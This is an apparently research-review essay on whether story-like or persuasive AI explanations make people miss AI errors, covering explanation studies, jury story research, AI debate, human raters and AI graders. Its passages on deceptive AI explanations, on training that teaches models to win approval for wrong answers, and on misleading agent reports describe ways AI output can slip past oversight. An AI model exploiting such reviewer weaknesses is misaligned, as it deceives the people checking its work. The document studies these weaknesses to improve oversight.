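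People can miss more of an AI's errors without becoming less accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations lead people to accept 3 more of every 100 right predictions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. Over 1,000 predictions, they accept 21 more right predictions and 21 more wrong ones, so their accuracy stays the same.

In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers had not planned this analysis and give no statistical test for it, so another study would have to confirm the result.

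The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with propaganda. These differences were not statistically significant. Even if we pool the persuasive and propaganda conditions and compare them with the other two, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy. With 80 people in each condition, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.21, the size of the effect in Ratcliff and Sun's meta-analysis.

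People took longest to answer after reading the propaganda, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. They may have doubted it or just found it confusing. The extra time did not make them more accurate.

### Reasons in prose are not stories

One person in the income task was a married 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Its neutral explanation was a numbered list of six reasons with bold headings. The persuasive explanation gave similar reasons in paragraphs, joined by words like "furthermore" and "moreover". The propaganda began "Ladies and gentlemen" and described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

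Of the three, the propaganda is the most like a story because it has a heroine with ambitions, though hardly anything happens to her. If story form made people check less, we might expect the propaganda to have raised reliance the most, but it did not. This is only weak evidence that story form doesn't reduce checking, because the researchers had also asked for bad arguments, and readers may have noticed them.

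The larger problem is that the experiment compared explanations with no explanation. People may have followed the AI more often because it gave any reasons at all, because those reasons contained useful information, or because the text was longer or fluent. Story form is a less likely cause, since most of the explanations were barely stories. We also can't attribute the effect to prose in particular, because the neutral explanations, which raised reliance most clearly, included at least one numbered list.

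All three explanations of the executive's income also addressed her 28-hour working week, the fact in the table that fit the prediction least well. The neutral list mentioned bonuses and stock options, the persuasive text suggested a high hourly wage, and the propaganda called her hours "a strategic choice". A reader who had begun to doubt the prediction because of her hours now had an answer. Such an answer could make people check less even if the text didn't absorb them, and it should work as well in a list as in a story.

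Other papers on AI explanations also use "narrative" loosely. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes narratives, which connect the facts of a case to the AI's decision by cause and effect, from descriptions, which only restate numerical scores in sentences. The distinction is useful, but an explanation can count as a narrative under it without characters or a plot.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested "narratives" of at most six bullet points about a forecast of a household's electricity use. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They did raise confidence, which the researchers attribute to the presence of text, regardless of its content. But the judges were AI models standing in for human readers, so the result can't show how a person would respond to a story.

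### Feature scores turned into stories

Some explanations look a little more like stories. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) started with SHAP, a common method that scores how much each fact about a case raised or lowered a prediction. They gave the scores to GPT-4 and asked for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences. One story began, "The student in question has been going through a challenging time."

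Members of the public read one story at a time and answered yes or no to whether it was convincing. They said yes in 93% of cases. These readers had not seen the scores, although Marusich and colleagues describe the result as people finding the stories more convincing than the scores alone. Data scientists, who also saw the scores, found the stories convincing in 78% of cases.

Martens and colleagues also tested how well 68 people understood an AI's decisions about loan applicants. Each person answered four questions using stories and the same four using SHAP charts, with a different applicant each time.

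| Question | With a story | With a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the best summary of the AI's reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Predicted how changes to the facts would affect the decision | 65% | 49% |
| Picked the statement that matched the explanation | 68% | 62% |
| Made the same credit decision as the AI | 44% | 44% |

The improvement was statistically reliable for the first two questions. The stories helped people understand the AI's reasons without making them more likely to agree with its decision, which is encouraging for oversight. But the last question did not distinguish right decisions from wrong ones, so the results don't show whether people caught more errors. SHAP charts are also hard for most people to read, so a plain list of the main reasons might have helped as much as a story.

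In GPT-4's story about one rejected applicant, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the table of facts printed with the story lists the housing as rented. A careful reader could catch this error, but none of the survey questions tested whether people notice such mistakes.

The stories also added causes that the scores can't show. A SHAP score can show that a student's poor health pushed the prediction towards failure, but not how. The story suggested that poor health might be making it hard for the student to focus. Five of the data scientists objected to such unsupported assumptions, and one called them "postulating beyond the facts". As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the added causes could make these accounts seem more probable than they are.

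Another data scientist found it easier to check a finished story against the scores than to work one out from the scores alone. That may well be true for an expert who has the scores, but the members of the public who judged the stories didn't have them.

### More acceptance, but no better judgement

An experiment with used cars shows more clearly what explanations do when the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and its advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the advice.

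| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% |
| d-prime | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

People accepted reliably more of the right advice when it came with explanations. How often they overrode wrong advice did not clearly change (p = .515), but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a hospital, to a rise of about four.

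The d-prime values, calculated here from the acceptance rates, are close to zero, so people could barely tell right advice from wrong. They would have made more correct decisions (75%) by accepting all the advice. Mishra and colleagues likewise conclude that explanations did not improve this ability. Accuracy went up because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

The experiment also tested a display that showed separate verdicts on the car's photographs and specifications alongside the overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, this display raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, the display made almost no difference.

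The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people seem to have treated it as confirmation. The numbered migration report could have the same effect, because four sound claims suggesting that the import succeeded may make the fifth look more reliable than it is.

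### Length, detail and deliberate deception

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an AI's answer without making them better at judging whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model had answered a question correctly. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), and others with a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

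People were more confident after short explanations than after the bare statements, and most confident after long ones. To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly picked right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, so the additional reasons did not help.

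The models' internal probabilities did much better on this measure, at 75% to 78%. People were less confident when a model wrote that it was not sure, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers selected only answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability.

Most of these participants were not experts on the questions, so an engineer who knows databases might get more out of a long explanation. Even so, the two migration reports differ in length. The story has 108 words and the list has 65, so if engineers trusted the story more, its length could be the reason.

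A smaller study suggests that people don't always check longer answers less. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 of GPT-5's answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers had sound reasoning but a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. But each question came with an answer of only one length, so the errors in the medium-length answers may just have been easier to spot.

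Explanations can also make a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, and people could change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, and half also saw a reason for it. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

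Wrong AI verdicts given without a reason raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better at resisting the wrong verdicts.

In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive reason described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, "including Raleigh". An invented detail like this may make the account easier to believe. It also makes the reason slightly more like a story, because it describes an event in particular places. However, the experiment compared giving reasons with giving none, and did not compare reasons that describe events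 with reasons that don't.

People still weighed the reasons to some extent, since their belief in false headlines rose less when the reason given did not logically support the verdict. Readers of the migration report might likewise notice that the matching totals don't support the claim that no customers were lost, although the gap in logic there is harder to see.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Text explanations led even these medically trained participants to rely on the AI too much. Adding a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the AI, reduced this overreliance.

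When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, an explanation full of errors helped people notice, while one with accurate details misled them into agreeing. Readers apparently took accurate details as a sign that the diagnosis was correct. An agent's report on its own work could easily mislead people in the same way, because most of what it describes may really have happened.

### Comparing stories with lists

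No published trial seems to have compared how well people find errors in a story and in a list of the same content. Such a trial would need at least four versions of each report to separate the effect of storytelling from that of layout.

| | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous prose | The agent tells what it did during the night | A paragraph gives each claim and its evidence |
| Numbered list | The same story, with one event per line | Each line gives one claim and its evidence |

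All four versions would need the same facts, the same errors and about the same length. Comparing the columns would show whether the story had an effect, and comparing the rows would show whether the layout did.

Suppose stories led reviewers to accept 48% of wrong claims instead of 40%, the shift that Ratcliff and Sun's average would produce if it carried over fully to checking. The trial would need about 600 judgments of wrong claims with a story and 600 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this. It would need more if each reviewer made several judgments, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Marusich and colleagues probably collected nearly 500 judgments of wrong predictions in each condition, so a trial of this size is feasible.

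Studies of other explanation formats have had mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the effect of text explanations depended on the reader's experience with AI. When the AI was wrong, text misled people with no experience 73.3% of the time and people with experience 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often (59.0%).

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) supports giving explanations more structure. People found the exact step where an AI's reasoning went wrong 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text. But this result may not apply to numbered lists, because clicking through a graph may itself make people look at each step.

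By contrast, the simplest text did best in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the solutions. The table shows three of the formats.

| Format | Planted errors located | Correct solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
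| A plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The experiment had only 50 participants, and each judged every format on a single problem, so these percentages are rough. All three formats were also laid out in steps, and none told a story. But the results give some reason to doubt that dividing a report into neat parts always makes it easier to check. Participants' favorite format overall was the plan, with 26% of the votes, ahead of the plain reasoning with 22%. If a company let its engineers choose the format of their agents' reports, they could therefore pick one in which they miss more errors.

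## Experiments with jurors, debate judges and AI graders

The engineer reads one account of what happened overnight, but jurors usually hear two accounts of the same evidence and decide which to believe. AI debate copies this arrangement, with two models arguing before a judge. Experiments with jurors and debate judges mostly test the last step of the argument, that errors get through review. They don't measure absorption or counterarguing. Human raters and AI graders often work without an opposing account, and developers use their verdicts to train new models.

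### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Witnesses give evidence in pieces and out of order. According to psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, a juror builds a story from this evidence, adding motives and events that no witness mentioned. The juror then learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions and picks the one that best fits the story. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) argue that jurors base their verdicts on this story rather than on the raw evidence.

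*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) explains that jurors accept a story more readily when it accounts for most of the evidence, doesn't contradict their beliefs, resembles how things usually happen and has no missing parts. They become less sure when a second story meets these conditions equally well. The migration story meets them. A story in which the restart copied forty customers twice and dropped forty others would fit the matching totals just as well, but the engineer would have to think of it alone.

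One of their experiments used 119 statements from a real trial in which a man called Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell. OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes how people read the statements, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story and also "remembered" statements that followed from it but that they had never read. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. An engineer who accepted the migration story might likewise recall a check for duplicates that the agent never mentioned. The memory test can't show that the stories caused the verdicts, though, because people could have decided first and built a story to justify their choice.

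Jurors also tend to neglect the legal requirements they are told to consider. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, had 20 students think aloud about lawsuits that accused companies of recklessness. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, and three worked through the legal requirements. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. A company that gives its reviewers a checklist can't assume that they will go through it.

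### The same evidence in a different order

In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories cause verdicts by changing how easily people could build a story from the evidence. They had 130 students listen to a 100-sentence summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 sentences for each side. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony in court. The prosecution always went first. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows the share who chose murder.

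| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Few experiments come this close to varying story form alone, because every student heard the same evidence. Changing the order moved the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. With about 33 students in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 26 to 68 points, which is large even at the lower end. When both sides used the same kind of order, conviction rates were similar whichever kind it was. So when two accounts compete, the danger comes from one side having the better story.

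Nobody knows which verdict was correct, so the experiment can't show whether story order made the students better or worse judges. Story order may simply have helped them understand the evidence. In a study described in *Diverging Decisions?*, mock jurors made decisions more in line with the evidence when it was presented as a chronological narrative than when it was sorted by legal issue. Students who heard only one side in story order may have followed that side well and the other badly. If so, putting both sides in story order would help, and breaking both up would make things worse.

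Both migration reports, including the numbered list, are in chronological order, so the order effect gives no reason to expect the engineer to check one less carefully than the other. The effect would matter more if one were sorted by topic.

The students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, although they split 59 to 41 on the verdict. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this result, and under the story model, two good stories should leave people less certain. Perhaps the students were confident because they could follow the case. If so, a debate judge's confidence may be a poor guide to whether the judge picked the right side.

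In an unpublished experiment that Hastie describes in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999), 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's. A cheerful summary at the top of an AI's report might similarly influence how people read the rest.

A weak alternative may not help. Hastie found conviction rates of 48% to 54% when the defence told a weak story and 42% to 45% when it told none. The difference could be due to chance, but the weak story didn't help the defence. A second AI that raises weak objections to the migration report might not protect the engineer either.

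Experience may change how people use stories. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, write that jurors give too little weight to whether a source is credible and whether each inference is sound. They also watched four trial judges work through two of the same cases. The judges built stories too, but they spent much more time than jurors on credibility and inference, and they looked from the start for the facts that would decide the verdict. An engineer who knows what a sound migration requires might look for the duplicate check in the same way. Four judges are too few to establish that experience has this effect, and experts have biases too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) cites a study in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first.

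One piece of evidence can fit two stories. In 2008 a Wisconsin jury convicted Mark Jensen of poisoning his wife Julie, who had left a letter naming him as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution presented the letter as the words of a frightened woman. The defence said she had planned to kill herself and frame her husband in revenge for an affair. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, reports that jurors understood the letter as part of the prosecution's story, and one called it a "clear road map". Griffin worries that stories can override doubts that are better supported by the evidence. She also thinks the story model is incomplete, because jurors combine stories with more analytical ways of weighing evidence.

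### Debates between AI models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, in which two equally capable models take turns arguing and a judge picks the winner. The designers hope that training the models to win will also make them truthful, because keeping a false account consistent should be harder than exposing its weak points. In the migration case, a second model could object to the matching totals, and the engineer would only have to recognise a good objection, which is easier than thinking of one.

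A detailed story could even be a handicap in a debate, because it gives an opponent more specific claims to attack. Hastie and Pennington argue that the prosecution in the O.J. Simpson trial committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation. The defence then found many small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions. Hastie and Pennington call their analysis speculative.

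Truth may have less of an advantage when the AI is sincerely mistaken. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A debater that believes a false answer could therefore argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share the false belief, and the copy defending the truth would be arguing for something it doesn't believe. Debate might then expose lies better than honest mistakes, and the flaw in the migration report looks like an honest mistake.

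Debate gave encouraging early results with human judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it on difficult reading comprehension questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Khan and colleagues also had judges consult a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered their accuracy, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

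Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, where people often start with firm opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge read a claim, such as one about how well cloth masks block viruses, and decided whether it was true. The judge then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side. Judges could ask questions during the rounds and gave a final answer at the end. The table shows their accuracy before and after the rounds.

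| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, although the difference among sceptics was not statistically reliable. When judges were right at first and the adviser argued against them, only 49% were still right at the end.

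Judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. This gives a d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell good advice from bad, of roughly 0.7. With the same d-prime and no leaning towards the adviser, they would have been right about 63% of the time, compared with the 70% they achieved with debate. Debate therefore seems to have helped judges tell true from false, as well as stopping them from being too lenient towards one source.

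The comparison overstates the usual harm of trusting an adviser, because this adviser was right only about half the time. Most people use models that are right much more often, so agreeing with them leads to fewer mistakes.

### What a storyteller could do in a debate

Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify how the debaters and advisers tried to persuade people. The debaters and advisers mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories. Both models detected conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims in debates. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help when both sides argue from evidence. None of these debate studies seems to have given one side a story and the other a plain argument.

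Suppose judges normally pick the true answer in 70% of debates, and story order helps a debater as much as it helped the lawyers in the Johnson trial. Judges would then pick the true answer about 88% of the time when only the true side had a good story, but about 46% of the time when only the false side did. (The calculation moves the judges' threshold by half the distance between the 78% and 31% groups, measured in standard deviations.) If the two situations were equally common, average accuracy would still be 67%, so an experiment that reported only the average could easily miss the effect of the stories. That effect would become a serious problem if models told better stories when they were wrong.

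Debate rules could limit storytelling. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources and required proper citations. A stricter design could show the judge which quotations match the source exactly, which would make it harder to invent a witness. Another could limit the length of each turn, which would leave less room for scene-setting but also less room to answer objections. Neither rule would stop a debater from arranging accurate quotations into a misleading story. In the Johnson experiment, changing only the order of the sentences changed the verdict.

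More recent results on debate are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The difference between them matters because developers would like to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, however, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 19 points more accurate when it judged a debate than when it judged a single adviser. The two findings may be compatible, because a judge can do better with debate than with a misleading adviser and still not correct its own first answer.

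A stronger AI may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Success became less likely in all four as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate had the highest success rate.

### Human raters and the answers they reward

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human ratings can make evaluators approve more of its wrong answers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters reward the model for errors they miss. Training could teach models to tell more stories if raters missed more errors in them, but it would teach models to tell fewer if raters disliked stories or checked them more closely.

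Letting people question the model does not necessarily solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People chose between two answers, discussed the question with an AI model and could then change their minds. They knew the model was usually right, and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all the model's answers. Telling some of them that they could earn a bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

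In 72 conversations, people still gave the right answer when the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the model happened to support the correct answer during the conversation. An engineer could also question the migration agent, for example by asking how it had ruled out duplicates, whether its report was a story or a list.

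Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, but in an unplanned analysis they were more often right when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Perhaps they looked mainly for confirmation, or found that most of the details were true.

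Developers could also use debate to produce the ratings. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument before deciding how much to reward the answer. The critic's argument would give the judge a second account to consider, which ordinary raters often lack.

### AI models as graders

AI models now do much of the grading in tests of other models and in training. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) studied how the presentation of an answer affects such a model's judgement. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered multiple-choice questions from five collections. Each model then saw a different answer from another model and had to choose between the two. The other model's answer was correct about half the time.

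Sometimes the models compared the two answers side by side, and sometimes the new answer came as a user's reply, which varied in tone and amount of reasoning. The table shows averages across the eight models for five of the seven versions, with d-prime calculated here from those averages.

| How the new answer appeared | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own | 55.7% | 31.1% | about 0.6 |
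| Formal reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | about 0.5 |
| Formal reply with no reasoning | 31.7% | 16.4% | about 0.5 |
| Casual reply expressing doubt | 64.5% | 42.5% | about 0.6 |
| Casual, assertive reply | 92.9% | 75.7% | about 0.8 |

The casual, assertive reply contained no reasons, yet the models accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers presented this way. They became far more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their d-prime was if anything slightly higher. Kim and Khashabi measure success by subtracting the third column from the second, and on that measure the side-by-side comparison does best. The two measures give different results partly because the gap between the columns has to shrink when a model accepts nearly everything. The d-prime values are also rough, since the eight models behaved very differently.

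Tone may not be the only cause of the leniency. The formal replies asked the model to assess the new answer and consider its own earlier analysis, while the assertive one only stated what the answer should be. Being asked to assess something could make a model more careful, whatever the tone.

More reasoning also made the models more likely to change their answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Its quality mattered too. When another AI model scored a sample of the arguments, the ones that changed a model's answer tended to be better than the model's original reasoning, and the ones that failed tended to be worse. Kim and Khashabi also cite earlier studies in which AI graders preferred longer responses of similar quality. Such a grader might favour the migration story over the list just because the story is longer.

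Kim and Khashabi did not test anecdotes or stories, and the models they used are now old. A bias towards stories in an AI grader would need a different explanation from the same bias in people, because theories of absorption depend on feelings and mental images that a model may not have. Researchers could easily test for this bias, because an AI grader could judge hundreds of matched stories and lists in minutes, while human reviewers would need days.

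## How often AI models tell stories in ordinary use

Stories can reduce how much people check AI output only if models tell stories. The storytelling chatbots in Hackenburg's trial had been prompted to do so. Other researchers have looked at what models write when nobody asks for a story, and at what happens when people tell each other stories online. These studies show how often stories occur and what tends to accompany them, but not which errors readers missed, because the researchers didn't plant errors or record what readers checked.

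### What models write by default

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now develop gluten intolerance when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. An AI model played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or sharing anecdotes. In half of the resulting 6,000 conversations, they told the answering model to be persuasive, and in the other half they told it only to write the next reply.

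Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three of 40 persuasive techniques. For comparison, the researchers also had labels assigned to 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. The table shows how often some techniques appeared when the models had no instructions to persuade. Some Reddit figures are calculated from the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

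| | AI replies | Reddit comments | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | 63.4% | 37 more in AI replies |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 46 more in AI replies |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% | 29 more in AI replies |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9 more in AI replies |
| Non-expert testimony | – | – | 8 more in Reddit comments |
| Appeal to negative emotion | – | – | 10 more in Reddit comments |

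Non-expert testimony, the word of an ordinary person, is the closest of these to a personal story. For example, someone on Reddit might write that they gave up bread last year and their stomach aches stopped. But testimony can also be just "it worked for me", with no events in it, so the eight-point difference doesn't measure storytelling exactly.

The six most common techniques in the AI replies included encouragement, at 19.6%, but not storytelling. Storytelling was therefore prominent in at most about a fifth of replies, and possibly far fewer. If, as assumed before, a story leads reviewers to accept 48% of wrong answers instead of 40%, and a fifth of all wrong answers came as stories, the overall rate would rise only from 40% to 41.6%. Even a real effect of stories on checking would thus do little damage on average in ordinary chatbot answers, though it could still matter to the people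 who received the stories.

The labelling could have missed some stories. Each reply could get only three labels, so a long, reasoned answer with a two-sentence anecdote might have been labelled for its logic and framing instead. Only 58% of the labels that Gemini gave to a test set of AI replies matched one from the human experts. The users were also simulated, and real people may ask for examples and experiences more often.

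Still, when the simulated user shared anecdotes, the models did not seem to tell more stories in response. They complimented the user more often (up 16 points), but their overall mix of techniques hardly changed. When instructed to persuade, they relied even more on logic, which appeared in 77.4% of those replies. Hackenburg's chatbots were likewise most persuasive when they used facts.

### Sympathy without stories

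The models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, and they also used appeals to positive emotion, affirmation and compliments more often than on the other three topics. They used logical appeals much less often, in roughly 40% of replies compared with 76% to 82% on the other topics. The 40% is an estimate that assumes each topic supplied about the same number of replies.

Emotion is one part of being absorbed in a story, but an AI reply can be warm without telling one. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave 24,114 posts from 55 mental health forums on Reddit to three models and compared the replies with 138,758 human ones. Replies by GPT-4-Turbo, the main model in the comparison, scored 19% higher than the human replies on a measure of empathy and 62% higher on emotional support.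 But they used "I" and similar words 70% less and referred to the past 62% less. The researchers also read a sample of 50 posts with their replies and found that people often shared their own experiences, while the AI did not.

The models in this comparison are old, and a developer could easily make a newer one chattier. But the finding fits the audit, perhaps because a chatbot has no past of its own to draw on.

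Kind replies could still affect checking in other ways. Someone in distress may come to like a chatbot that encourages them and question its advice less, as Moyer-Gusé's model predicts for likeable characters. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much affirmation could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. Those would be effects of warmth, and an experimenter who compared a warm story with a cold list could not separate them from the effect of the story.

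### Stories and changed minds on Reddit

People tell stories when they argue online, and those who do seem to change more minds. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta symbol (Δ) and usually an explanation.

Seven students first judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story. Smaller groups of these students also rated story features such as suspense from 1 to 5. The researchers trained language models on these judgments and used them to score 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. They then tested whether more story-like comments earned more deltas, controlling for the comment's length, its author and the person it was trying to persuade.

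Comments that the model classed as stories had 1.86 times the odds of earning a delta, which marks a comment that changed the poster's mind. About 1% of comments earn one, so if 10 of every 1,000 comments without a story did, about 18 of every 1,000 with a story would.

Nabhani and colleagues also examined which story features were associated with success. The next table shows how the odds of a delta changed with each standard deviation increase in a feature, with the other features and length held constant.

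| Feature | Meaning | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Hints about past events with details missing | +82% |
| Suspense | Hints about what will happen, with the outcome delayed | +16% |
| Event sequencing | Events in order of time | +6% |
| Agency | Clear characters who drive the action | +3% |
| Surprise | Unexpected information about an event | −11% |

Characters and connected events, which make a text a story, had little to do with a comment's success once curiosity was taken into account. This might mean that a comment persuades by making the reader want to know more, which a good argument can also do. But the features overlap a great deal, so it is hard to separate their effects. When the researchers replaced the ratings with a yes or no for each feature, surprise went from lowering the odds of success by 11% to raising them by 51%.

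Two earlier studies of the same forum, one by Nabhani's own group, found little or no link between stories and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues think the earlier work lost information by classifying each text as either a story or not. This can't fully explain the difference, because their own yes-or-no classification also showed a clear link. Their models learned from different judgments of what counts as a story, and the students who made those judgments agreed only moderately with one another.

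The link may not be causal, either. Some topics, such as dating, probably attract more personal stories and are also ones people change their minds about more easily than abortion. People with relevant experience may tell more stories and also make better points. The researchers did not control for topic, and controlling for the author doesn't help if the same person tells stories only about subjects they know well.

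A delta also doesn't mean that the poster stopped checking. In one discussion that the paper reproduces, the poster called "be yourself" totally useless advice. A commenter described trying to act like someone else on dates until family, friends and finally a date had all told them to be themselves. The poster awarded a delta and mentioned the example. One true case is enough to refute the claim that the advice is useless to everybody, so the poster may have weighed the story well, even though they had no way to check whether it had happened.

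By contrast, telling a chatbot to use stories made no difference on average in Hackenburg's trial. But those chatbots had to tell a story near the start of every conversation, while the commenters chose when to tell one and could draw on their own lives. A model that learned to tell stories only when they suit the topic might do better than those chatbots.

### What human raters reward

How often future models tell stories depends partly on whether raters prefer stories when they compare answers for training. People generally seem to prefer answers that are less like stories. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring differences between paired answers in seven collections of these preferences, and estimated how each difference affects an answer's chance of winning at a given length. Across the collections, raters consistently favoured answers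 that were direct and on topic, and answers that used structured formatting instead of paragraphs. In data from Chat Arena, a website where users compare models, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often.

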